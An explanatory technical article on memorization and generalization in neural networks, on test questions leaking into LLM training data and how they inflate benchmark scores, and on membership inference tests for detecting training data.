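Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested whether networks learn real data the way they learn noise. They trained a network 100 times from different random starts, stopping after one pass through the data, and measured how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. With real images, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random noise instead, all the examples were about equally hard. If a network simply memorized, every example should be equally hard, so the difference suggests that the networks were using patterns that some images fit better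 than others.

When only some of the training examples were noise, accuracy on new images rose early in training, then fell as the networks began to memorize the noise. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, explains the early rise by how training adjusts the weights. Correctly labelled images of cats all push the weights in a similar direction, while randomly labelled ones push in different directions and largely cancel out, so the network learns the shared pattern first.

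Memorization and generalization did compete during the later fall, since memorizing made the predictions worse. But a larger network sometimes avoided the damage. On handwritten digits with noise mixed in, Arpit's team got the best accuracy on new images from networks with more capacity than clean data required. They suggest that the extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned about real digits. They found no such benefit for random labels on CIFAR-10.

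### Double descent and benign overfitting

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) describes a pattern known as double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data falls, then rises to a peak near the size at which the model is just large enough to fit its training set exactly, and then falls again. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the peak to sensitivity to noise. A model with barely enough weights to fit the data can do so in very few ways, so a few wrong labels can distort all its predictions. A much larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training may settle on a smoother one. This doesn't mean that larger models always generalize better. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) also notes that researchers have rigorous accounts of the curve only for simple models.

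Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes the damage as local, with the model giving wrong answers near a memorized mistake and following the general pattern elsewhere. Classical guarantees can't explain this. If 5% of the labels are wrong and a network fits them all, its training error is zero, but even the best predictor would disagree with about 5% of equally noisy new labels. Training error therefore understates the error on new labels by at least five points, however much data there is. Many researchers attribute benign overfitting to a built-in preference for simple solutions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no theorem linking an individual model's simplicity to good predictions.

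### When accuracy requires memorization

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, makes a stronger claim, that the most accurate predictions sometimes depend on memorizing.

A program that learns to recognize birds from 50,000 photographs has to handle many subgroups, such as different species seen from different angles. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, which statisticians call a long-tailed distribution. As a result, many subgroups will appear in only one training photograph. A penguin looks so unlike other birds that the program may not be able to work out the label of a lone penguin photograph from the rest of the data. It can then get that photograph right only by storing its label.

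Storing the only example of a subgroup helps with new photographs if the subgroup isn't too rare. If penguins make up about one photograph in 50,000, more will turn up, and the stored example will help the program recognize them, but if they make up one in a billion, the program will probably never see another. A single photograph doesn't show how rare its subgroup is, so the program can't pick out only the useful examples to store. A long tail contains enough useful ones to affect accuracy, so to get close to the best possible accuracy, the program has to store every one-off example, including some that it will never need.

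The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled examples. As Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) explain in *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning*, a model can't tell a mislabelled example from a useful example of a rare subgroup during training. In a common subgroup, the other examples show that the label is wrong, and memorizing it can do harm.

Feldman calculates how much a program's expected error rate rises if it fails to fit one-of-a-kind examples, when the *i*-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. Each one that the program fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error rate. Failing on all of them would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. Lucky guesses among ten categories would reduce that to about 7, which is still large compared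 with the best possible error rate of about 15%.

His definition of memorization compares training with and without an example:

mem(*i*) = P(correct on *i* after training with *i*) − P(correct on *i* after training without *i*)

A label counts as memorized if this score is above some threshold, such as 0.5. The average score equals the expected gap between accuracy on training data and on new data. The fully connected network in the table had a gap of 48 points, so its average memorization score should be about 0.48. It had memorized a great deal, but it also recognized new photographs five times as often as random guessing would.

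Feldman finds some support in training methods that protect privacy by limiting how much a network can depend on any one example. In one comparison, networks scored 98% on handwritten digits and 82.7% on house numbers with this protection, and 99.2% and 92.8% without it. These methods may also hurt accuracy in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of memorization.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, who had led the random-label study, later tested the theory on image classification by estimating how much individual training examples influenced a network's predictions. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that their results supported the theory. It also reports support from *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), which describes itself as the first test of the theory on language tasks. But the survey notes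 that the theoretical results may not carry over to more typical datasets.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features.

Many cases in language require a model to both learn a rule and memorize exceptions. A team at Google DeepMind gives the example of English plurals. Adding "s" is usually right, but a model has to memorize that the plural of "child" is "children". Memorizing this exception lets it keep the simple rule for other nouns. Arbitrary facts, such as which team a basketball player is on, follow no rule, so memorizing them doesn't compete with learning one.

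### Grokking

In grokking, a network quickly memorizes its training examples but generalizes only much later. After it gets the whole training set right, it does badly on new examples for a long stretch of training, then improves sharply. This happened in the network trained on modular addition, which memorized sums before it learned an algorithm. Researchers have since worked out the circuit it uses.

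One explanation is that the general solution is more compact, just as the formula for the baker's problem was shorter than a long list of its answers. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If a network needs larger weights to store more separate answers, the penalty keeps pushing it away from the memorized solution even after that solution fits the training set perfectly. A rule that fits equally well with smaller weights can then gradually replace it. On this account the two solutions do compete, and the rule wins if the training set is large enough. With very few examples, the memorized answers may need smaller weights than the rule, so weight decay would not push the network to replace them.

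### Language models that memorize wrong sums

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small language model on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, after replacing 5% of the answers with wrong ones. In each wrong answer, every digit differed from the correct digit, so the model couldn't get it by adding. For example, one item read 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. By the end of training, the model gave the wrong answers it had been trained on for these items and correctly answered nearly all of the new sums in a test set.

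The model learned to add before it memorized the corrupted answers. Early in training, it gave the correct sum for nearly all the corrupted items, although it had never seen those items with their correct answers. It later switched to the wrong answers in its training data.

The researchers also checked which first digit the trained model would have given if it had stopped at an earlier layer. For the corrupted items, the second-to-last layer gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the stored wrong digit about 10% of the time. At the final layer, the figures were roughly 0% and 100%. The model was still computing much of the correct answer, then replacing it with the stored one.

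Recall also depended on the calculation. A second model answered questions like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", where working out the answer requires first identifying Adam's mentor, Drew. When the researchers erased the information about the mentor inside the model, it became worse at recalling stored wrong answers, even though recalling a stored answer should not require identifying Drew. The effect on correct answers to new questions was larger.

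The models were small and few of their training labels were wrong, and Du and colleagues expect generalization to collapse as the share of wrong labels grows. Still, the experiment shows that a language model can memorize an answer that contradicts a rule without losing the rule.

### A trade-off in very small models

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, report that memorization and generalization exclude each other. They trained four language models on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. The smallest model, with about 1,500 weights, solved all four omitted problems, while the three larger ones, with up to 10.6 million weights, solved none. When the models were trained to memorize 50 capital cities, the smallest learned only 8% of them and the others learned them all. No model solved the omitted problems after training on arithmetic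 and capitals together.

This is weak evidence for a general trade-off. It comes from only four test problems, and Barron and White reported each model's scores from its best point in training, which they chose partly by performance on those same problems. The smallest model also scored 0% on additions that included numbers from 10 to 19, so it had hardly learned to add.

Learning a rule also offered the larger models little advantage over memorizing the answers. At 5 binary digits per answer, the 196 training problems take about 1,000 digits to store, which is as much as the earlier description-length example allowed for the baker's formula. The largest model did not grok in 1.5 million training steps, which is what one would expect if the list took no more digits to store than the rule. Du's team trained a model much bigger than Barron and White's smallest, and it learned to add from 40,000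 examples, so size alone doesn't prevent generalization.

Commercial language models, by contrast, can store only a small fraction of their training text. Arpit's team points out that memorizing becomes impossible once a dataset outgrows a network's capacity, whereas each new example of a real pattern provides more evidence of that pattern. Limited storage should therefore favour learning a general method, where one exists, over memorizing individual examples.

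### Adding a lookup table on purpose

If memorization crowded out reasoning, giving a model a better memory should make it reason worse. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a language model such a memory by adding a large lookup table called Engram. The model uses the last two or three tokens to fetch an entry from the table, and a gate reduces the entry's effect if it doesn't suit the context. The gate opens most strongly at the end of names and stock phrases, such as "Alexander the Great".

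The researchers compared this model with one that had no table. Both were mixtures of experts, which have many sub-networks but use only a few for each token. Both had 26.7 billion parameters, used the same number of parameters for each token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The Engram model had 55 selectable sub-networks instead of 72, to make room for its table of 5.7 billion parameters.

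| Test | What it covers | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH | varied reasoning puzzles | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| MATH | harder mathematics problems | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| HumanEval | writing short programs | 37.8 | 40.8 |

Reasoning scores rose along with knowledge scores, and the largest gain in the table is on reasoning puzzles. Cheng and colleagues think this is because an ordinary model uses several early layers to piece together familiar phrases. One model, for example, took about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person. A lookup does this at once and frees the later layers for other tasks. As evidence, they found that the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the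 comparison model.

When the researchers switched off the table, the finished model kept only 29% of its trivia score but 81% to 93% of its reading comprehension scores. They were more cautious about interpreting the results for reasoning, because removing a component that a model has trained with can disrupt complex tasks for other reasons.

Memory and computation did compete for parameters. In smaller test models, predictions were best when the table got 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token. Much larger shares made predictions worse because they left too few sub-networks.

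In its review *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, the chip company Graphcore is largely convinced, but worries that the gains may depend on other features of DeepSeek's design. The tests are also public, so better recall of leaked questions could account for part of the improvement. Such recall is unlikely to explain all of it, because an entry that depends on only two or three tokens can store a phrase but hardly a complete problem.

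### What follows from finding that a model memorizes

Stored and calculated answers compete when they differ on the same item, because the model can give only one of them. In the experiment with wrong sums, the model gave the stored answer on the corrupted items but still added correctly elsewhere. "It memorizes, so it does not reason" is therefore a bad inference about a model as a whole. The inference is stronger when a large share of the training answers are wrong, or when the training set is so small that storing the answers takes no more capacity than learning a rule.

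If a model has memorized the answer to a question, answering it correctly is little evidence of reasoning, because recall and calculation give the same output. Du's team could tell recall from calculation because the memorized answers were wrong.

A misprint would distinguish recall from calculation. Suppose many websites gave the baker's takings as 136 dollars instead of 126. A model that answered 136 would almost certainly be recalling the misprint, but it might still work out the right total if the problem were changed so that the baker sold 15 loaves in the morning.

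## Test questions found in training data and what they do to scores

When developers publish a model's training data, researchers can search it for test questions. A match doesn't show whether the exposure changed the model's score, so researchers also put test questions into training data on purpose and measure the effect.

### Searching for matching words

The oldest method is to search the corpus for runs of words or characters that also appear in a test question. OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words when it checked GPT-3 and 50 characters when it checked GPT-4. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) counted a translation test example as contaminated if its longest match with the corpus covered more than 70% of the original sentence or of its translation. About 10% of the examples were already in the public data they had planned to use as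 a clean starting point.

The choice of rule affects which pages are flagged. The baker's problem has 29 words. Suppose a website has a copy in which a loaf costs 4 dollars instead of 3. The two versions share a run of 18 words, or 62% of the problem, so the 13-word rule flags the copy and the 70% rule doesn't. Both rules miss the florist's problem, which shares almost no phrases with the baker's but has the same answer, 126. The answer on the website is 168. A search for matching words can therefore flag a page that would mislead a model relying on recall and miss one that would help it.

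Published contamination rates are hard to compare. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of GPT-3 that flagged over 90% of the examples in some tests, and another of Meta's Llama 2 that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU's exam questions.

### Searching for matching meaning

To find reworded questions, researchers compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

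cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing their meaning, is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. But two problems about selling bread can have similar embeddings and need quite different solutions, so a person or a language model still has to judge the closest matches one by one. A language model can judge far more pairs than people could.

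Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates of test questions. They embedded all of its post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining and midtraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test question, they took up to 100 of the closest matches from each dataset and used one of Google's Gemini models to identify the duplicates. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the pairs the first had accepted.

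Researchers found at least one semantic duplicate in training data for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

The reliability of these figures depends on the judge's accuracy. Spiesberger's team labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that the first judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Even a low error rate matters because each question had at least 100 chances to produce a false alarm. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1.4% would give 76% of the questions a "duplicate" even if none existed. The second judge should have removed many of these errors. The single closest match was also a duplicate for 28% of CodeForces questions and about 90% of MBPP questions, far more than false alarms could explain.

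Spiesberger and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and they searched only 1% of the pretraining data. The MBPP result is reliable, but the CodeForces figure could be too high or too low.

The definition of a duplicate is also broad. A training problem can be more general than the test question and still count, as long as learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in the midtraining data is a function that does the same thing with different code. By this standard, a good Python textbook would contain duplicates of much of a beginners' test. The MBPP result therefore shows that Olmo 3 had seen the methods for these exercises, as we would expect of any model trained on code.

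Searching by meaning can't find every source that could help a model answer test questions either. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genetics test written from published case reports. The questions never leaked, but the reports are on the web, and a model can recall the answers from them.

### What the standard filters remove

Developers usually try to remove test questions before training. Spiesberger's team applied several published filters to the duplicates they had found, with these results.

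| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-word match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The filters would probably do better on raw text, because the Olmo team had already filtered this data. The remaining duplicates were mostly ones that word matching doesn't catch.

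Some developers now check training data for text similar in meaning to test questions, as well as for matching wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The post-training set was small enough to make this manageable, with about 5 million possible pairs. Checking trillions of tokens of pretraining text as carefully would take far more computation.

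Spiesberger's team found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since corrected the mistake.

Copies of test questions in the training data seem to have had only a small effect on Olmo 3's score. The model scored 18% on ZebraLogic after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after preference tuning and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the preference-tuning data, so they attribute the rise to 28.4% to better general reasoning and the last rise mainly to the copies. That last rise was only 4.5 points, although about half of the test was in the training data.

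### Finetuning on duplicates

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger's team divided each of three tests in half and finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote step-by-step solutions for the model to learn from. The team tested the model on both halves and on a related test. From MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, they used only the 250 murder mysteries, each with two suspects. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its results for semantic duplicates use the version that differed most from the originals for MuSR and simple rewordings for ZebraLogic.

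| Test | Training material | Questions with a duplicate | Other questions | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
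| MBPP | exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 22 points both on the half of the questions with duplicates in the model's training data and on the half without. Stored answers can't explain the gain on the second half. But the model's score on a related set of detective puzzles hardly changed, so there is no sign that it got better at such puzzles in general. Spiesberger's team calls this pattern shallow generalization. The model that learned a template for the baker's problem showed a similar pattern, since it could handle new numbers but not a reversed question.

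The evidence that the gain was shallow is weaker than the evidence that it didn't come from memory. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective puzzles, where guessing would give about 24%, and a test that a model can barely do won't show a modest improvement in its reasoning. The related test for ZebraLogic consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues admit that both comparisons are imperfect.

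It is also unclear whether the training material had to duplicate test questions to raise scores. Finetuning on the text in Olmo 3's data most similar to MuSR hardly raised them, which the researchers take as evidence that similar topics aren't enough. But they found nothing like a MuSR mystery in that data. New mysteries written in the same format, with no counterpart on the test, might have worked as well as duplicates.

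Results differed on the other tests. Training on exact copies of MBPP questions helped mostly with those same questions, as memorization predicts. Training on semantic duplicates helped with both the half of MBPP they duplicated and the other half. It also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, by about 12 points, which looks more like a real gain in programming ability. The 7-point rise on the other half of MBPP is uncertain because each score has a standard error of more than 3 points. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. That comparison is harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on many of the ZebraLogic puzzles.

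### Duplicates at a realistic rate

A model finetuned only on duplicates sees far more of them than it would in ordinary data, so Spiesberger's team used MBPP to estimate how often they occur naturally. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches were duplicates, so roughly 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given question. The team applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary finetuning examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries.

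After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than a model finetuned without duplicates. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points.

For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the model without duplicates getting worse. It fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten, which is about as good as guessing because each mystery has two suspects. The Qwen results are more convincing because those models improved even without duplicates and improved more with them.

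The "realistic" rate may not apply to other tests. It comes from beginners' programming exercises, which are common on the web, and the search found no duplicates of MuSR. The natural rate may be close to zero for an unusual test. When many people copy and discuss a test, a commercial corpus might contain more duplicates of it than Olmo 3's corpus does, especially if the developer generates reworded problems as training data.

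### Planting test questions in pretraining

Finetuning comes at the end of training, so models are tested soon after seeing any questions leaked at that stage. To study leaks in pretraining, Kocyigit's team trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They saved the models at several points, before any translation tests had been added to the data, and continued training from there with 1, 10 or 100 copies of the tests mixed in. They could then compare models that differed in little except the leak.

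The study measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's wording matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. Leaking test sentences into the training data together with their translations raised scores by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one. Leaking only one side of each pair had small and inconsistent effects. Scores rose much less on a clean test from the following year, with a gap of up to 26 points between the two gains, so most of the improvement on the leaked test did not come from better translation.

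The leaks had no effect for languages that were missing from the rest of the training data. Even after training on 100 copies of a Yoruba test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only about 1 point when translating it into English. Models of these sizes apparently needed some knowledge of a language before they could use stored translations.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied tests in which the model has to write out a solution. They pretrained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 competition problems. Accuracy barely changed with up to about 10 copies, but jumped to nearly perfect at around 100.

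A hundred copies of the test is a lot for models this small. The largest trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, and each copy has about 1.4 million, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training data. Olmo 3's training data, at 5.9 trillion tokens, would need about 86,000 copies to reach the same share.

In almost every model, a single copy of the test in the training data lowered the prediction error on the test's text below the level that Schaeffer and colleagues estimated for a model trained without the test and with unlimited computing power. But those models still couldn't produce the answers. So evidence that a text affected a model's predictions doesn't show that it raised the model's score.

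### Why long answers are harder to recite

A model that recites a solution has to get one token after another right. If it has a 99.5% chance of continuing correctly at each token, it will complete a 100-token solution 61% of the time and a 400-token solution only 13% of the time. Real models become more certain as they go, because the tokens they have already recited identify the text. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the average surprise at the *t*-th token, measured as minus the logarithm of its probability, usually follows the formula

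*L*(*t*) = *E* + *A* *t*^(−α)

Here *E* is the part of the surprise that never goes away, and α is how fast the rest shrinks. If *E* is well above zero, the chance of completing the text falls exponentially with its length. If *E* is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the total surprise stays finite however long the text is, so the model can recite very long solutions. Between these cases, it can recite short solutions but eventually departs from the text of longer ones.

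Recitation is sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but only roughly halved those of models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test. On problems with solutions of about 400 tokens, a model trained on 316 copies lost almost all its accuracy. A steep drop in scores at higher temperatures is therefore a sign of recitation, at least in small models that can't do the mathematics any other way.

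### When a leak helps with reworded or new questions

Schaeffer's team also found that accuracy fell to almost zero when they reworded the leaked problems or changed their numbers, regardless of the number of copies they tested. The models behaved as if they had stored only the exact text of the problems.

What a model learns from a leaked question probably depends on what it can already do. Schaeffer's models could hardly do mathematics to begin with, whereas Olmo 3 could already solve many MuSR mysteries and then trained on worked solutions. This may be why leaked mysteries helped Olmo 3 solve other mysteries, while leaked MATH problems didn't help Schaeffer's models solve other problems.

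How much leaked questions raise a model's score on the rest of a test depends partly on how similar the test's questions are. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) finetuned Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on general instructions mixed with test questions, each repeated three times. On TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to popular misconceptions, accuracy rose from 29% to 98% on the leaked questions and from 27% to 86% on other questions from the same test. On MMLU, which covers subjects such as law and chemistry, it rose from 45% to 89% on the leaked questions but only from 41% to 48% on others. A model can apply one trick to all of TruthfulQA, which is to avoid the answer most people would give, whereas MMLU's questions have less in common.

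The leaks in these experiments taught models both answers and skills. To isolate the effect of learning answers, *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used 2,048 programming tasks that skill alone could not solve. Each task had four options, and the right one depended on an arbitrary association that appeared only in training. Singh trained two versions of each model on opposite halves of the tasks, repeating each record 32 times, so for every task, one version was trained on its answer and the other wasn't.

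Model versions that hadn't seen the answers scored 25%, the score expected from guessing. Those that had seen them scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher. If a model guessed whenever it didn't remember an answer, it remembered about 4% to 14% of the answers. The size of the effect depends partly on Singh's choice to apply the finetuning at less than half strength.

Rewording the tasks left most of the effect in place, and changing the structure of the data or code left at least some of it. Success on a reworded question therefore doesn't rule out memory, because the model may have stored an association that the new wording still triggers.

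| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Dose | Largest gain on leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocyigit and colleagues | 1 billion | up to 100 copies in pretraining | about 9 BLEU points |
| Kocyigit and colleagues | 8 billion | up to 100 copies in pretraining | about 30 BLEU points |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 34 to 344 million | up to 3,162 copies in pretraining | from near zero to nearly 100% |
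| Chai and colleagues | 7 billion | 3 repetitions in finetuning | 69 percentage points |
| Singh | 7 and 31 billion | 32 repetitions in finetuning | 11 percentage points |

### How leaked questions fade

A leak affects scores less if the model then trains on enough new text. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that even 12 repetitions of a test question can eventually make no significant difference to accuracy. The text has to be new, since some of the effect remained in earlier studies that kept reusing the same data.

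*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found similar forgetting after inserting the answers to questions from seven tests early in training. Answers repeated 144 times still had a significant effect at the end of training, but those repeated an intermediate number of times did not. The answers repeated least also seemed to have a lasting effect, which the researchers suspect came from differences between the groups of questions.

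In one of Kocyigit's experiments, the larger model's BLEU score on a German-to-English test peaked at about 70 just after it trained on 100 copies of the test, then fell to about 40 over roughly 100,000 more training steps. Copies spread evenly through training had the largest effect at the end of training, because the model kept training on them. Leaks are most likely to occur this way in practice, since developers usually shuffle their data.

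Training on related problems can make a model forget leaked test solutions faster. When Schaeffer's team finetuned heavily contaminated models on MATH's separate training problems, the models became worse at predicting the leaked solutions but usually became better at predicting solutions to altered problems. So a model's test score can fall while its ability grows, if the score depended on reciting memorized solutions.

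Commercial models have more time to forget than these small ones did. A common rule of thumb is to pretrain on 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters that trains on 5.9 trillion tokens sees about 840 per parameter, which is 42 times as many. A few copies of a test early in pretraining may well have no effect by the end. Copies in post-training, like the ZebraLogic puzzles, are more worrying because little or no training follows.

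### Practice for the test without any leaked question

A developer can raise a model's test score without training it on any of the test questions. In 2024, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt introduced the term "training on the test task" for using knowledge of a test when training a model. For example, a developer who knows that a test contains problems like the baker's could generate 10,000 problems about other shopkeepers, with different numbers, and train the model on them. Training a model on the official training portion of GSM8K before testing it on GSM8K is a milder case.

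Training on such problems does make the model better at them, so its score reflects a real improvement. But the score can mislead anyone who compares the model with one that hasn't had this training, or who treats it as a measure of mathematical reasoning. A fairer comparison would give both models the same training first. In the experiment by Chai and colleagues, training on other TruthfulQA questions tripled Mistral's score on questions it had not been trained on.

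Keeping a test private doesn't prevent what Angulo and colleagues call distributional contamination, in which a question is new but its template appeared in the training data. They argue that this changes what the score measures, and they want developers to report how the score changes when questions are altered without changing the ability they require.

Spiesberger and colleagues take seriously the objection that if developers can train a model on every common task, it may be useful in practice even though it generalizes only to closely related tasks. They reply that developers should then say so, because readers take test scores as evidence about tasks outside the training data.

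### How much of a score contamination can explain

If a leak helps only with the leaked questions, it can add at most *c*(1 − *s*) to a model's score, where *c* is the share of the test that leaked and *s* is the share of those questions the model would otherwise get right. If 10% of the questions leaked and the model would have got 60% of them right anyway, the limit is 4 percentage points. For ZebraLogic, 49.5% of the questions leaked and the earlier score was 28.4%, so the limit is about 35 points, but the score rose by 4.5. The share of a test that leaked is therefore a poor guide to how much the leak helped.

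The limit doesn't hold for semantic duplicates or for practice on the same kind of task, because these can also raise scores on questions that never leaked. The best estimate of the gain at a plausible rate is the 10 to 11 points on MuSR. A gain that large can reverse the ranking of two models on an old public test, so small differences on such tests are weak evidence of which model reasons better.

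Much larger gains are possible, but in these experiments they required heavy repetition or test questions concentrated late in training. A developer could do either by accident, and outsiders would struggle to find out. Angulo and colleagues had two independent coders examine 41 model reports and evaluation papers, and none of the documents dealt with all five kinds of contamination that Angulo and colleagues distinguish.

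Nobody has run these experiments on the largest commercial models, and existing results don't settle whether leaks would raise their scores more or less. Kocyigit's larger model gained more from the same leak, but larger models also train on far more fresh text, which weakens a leak's effect. For now, contamination is a good explanation of a modest lead on a well-known test. A critic who attributes a high score mostly to contamination needs evidence of a heavy leak or one late in training, or of a sharp drop on comparable questions that the model can't have seen.

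## Testing for training data without access to the corpus

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they have to infer its contents from how the models behave. Membership inference is a way to guess whether a given text was in that data. Privacy researchers developed it to check whether models leak information about the people in their data, which is why they call such tests "attacks".

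### How the tests work

Training on a text makes its tokens slightly more probable, so a model should predict a text it has seen a little better than a similar one it hasn't. The simplest test uses the model's loss, which is its average surprise per token over a text of *N* tokens:

loss(*x*) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

If the loss is below some threshold, the tester concludes that the text was in the training data. But *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) points out that new text can get a low loss if it is repetitive, and training text can get a high one if it contains rare tokens. The baker's problem could easily cause a false positive, because a model that has learned the template from similar problems will predict its wording well.

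A second test subtracts a reference model's loss on the text from the loss of the model being tested. If both losses are low, the text is probably just easy to predict, but if only the tested model's loss is low, that model may have trained on the text. The reference model should have trained on similar data that didn't include the text. Such models are hard to find because most developers collect the same public web pages.

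A third test looks only at the tokens the model found hardest to predict. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text it has seen contains fewer. Their test, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the *k*% least likely tokens:

Min-K%(*x*) = (1/*E*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁), summed over those *E* tokens only

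A higher value suggests that the model has seen the text. Shi and colleagues found that *k* = 20 worked best.

Suppose each of the first ten words of the baker's problem, "A baker sells 14 loaves in the morning and twice", is one token, and a model gives eight of them a probability of 0.5 whether or not it has seen the problem. The other two, "baker" and "14", are harder to guess. A model that hasn't seen the problem gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, and one that has seen it gives them 0.05 and 0.2. Using natural logarithms, the average loss is 1.41 for the first model and 1.02 for the second, a gap of 0.39. With *k* = 20, Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the two hard words and gives −4.26 and −2.30, a gap of 1.96.

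The larger gap between seen and unseen texts helps only if their scores don't vary just as much for other reasons. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% tends to mistake unseen texts for training data when they are made up of common words. A refined version, Min-K%++, corrects for this kind of difference but needs the probability of every token in the model's vocabulary, which isn't available for closed models such as GPT-3.

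### Early successes that depended on dates

Researchers usually score these tests by AUC, the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen training text as more familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Min-K% averaged 0.72 in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, which used Wikipedia articles about events. The training articles dated from before 2017, and the unseen ones from 2023 or later.

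A model that finished training in 2022 will assign low probability to the names and events of 2023, regardless of which older articles it was trained on. The tests could therefore score well just by distinguishing old articles from new ones.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They ran five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. These models were trained on the Pile, a published corpus with a held-out portion drawn from the same sources. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except code from GitHub.

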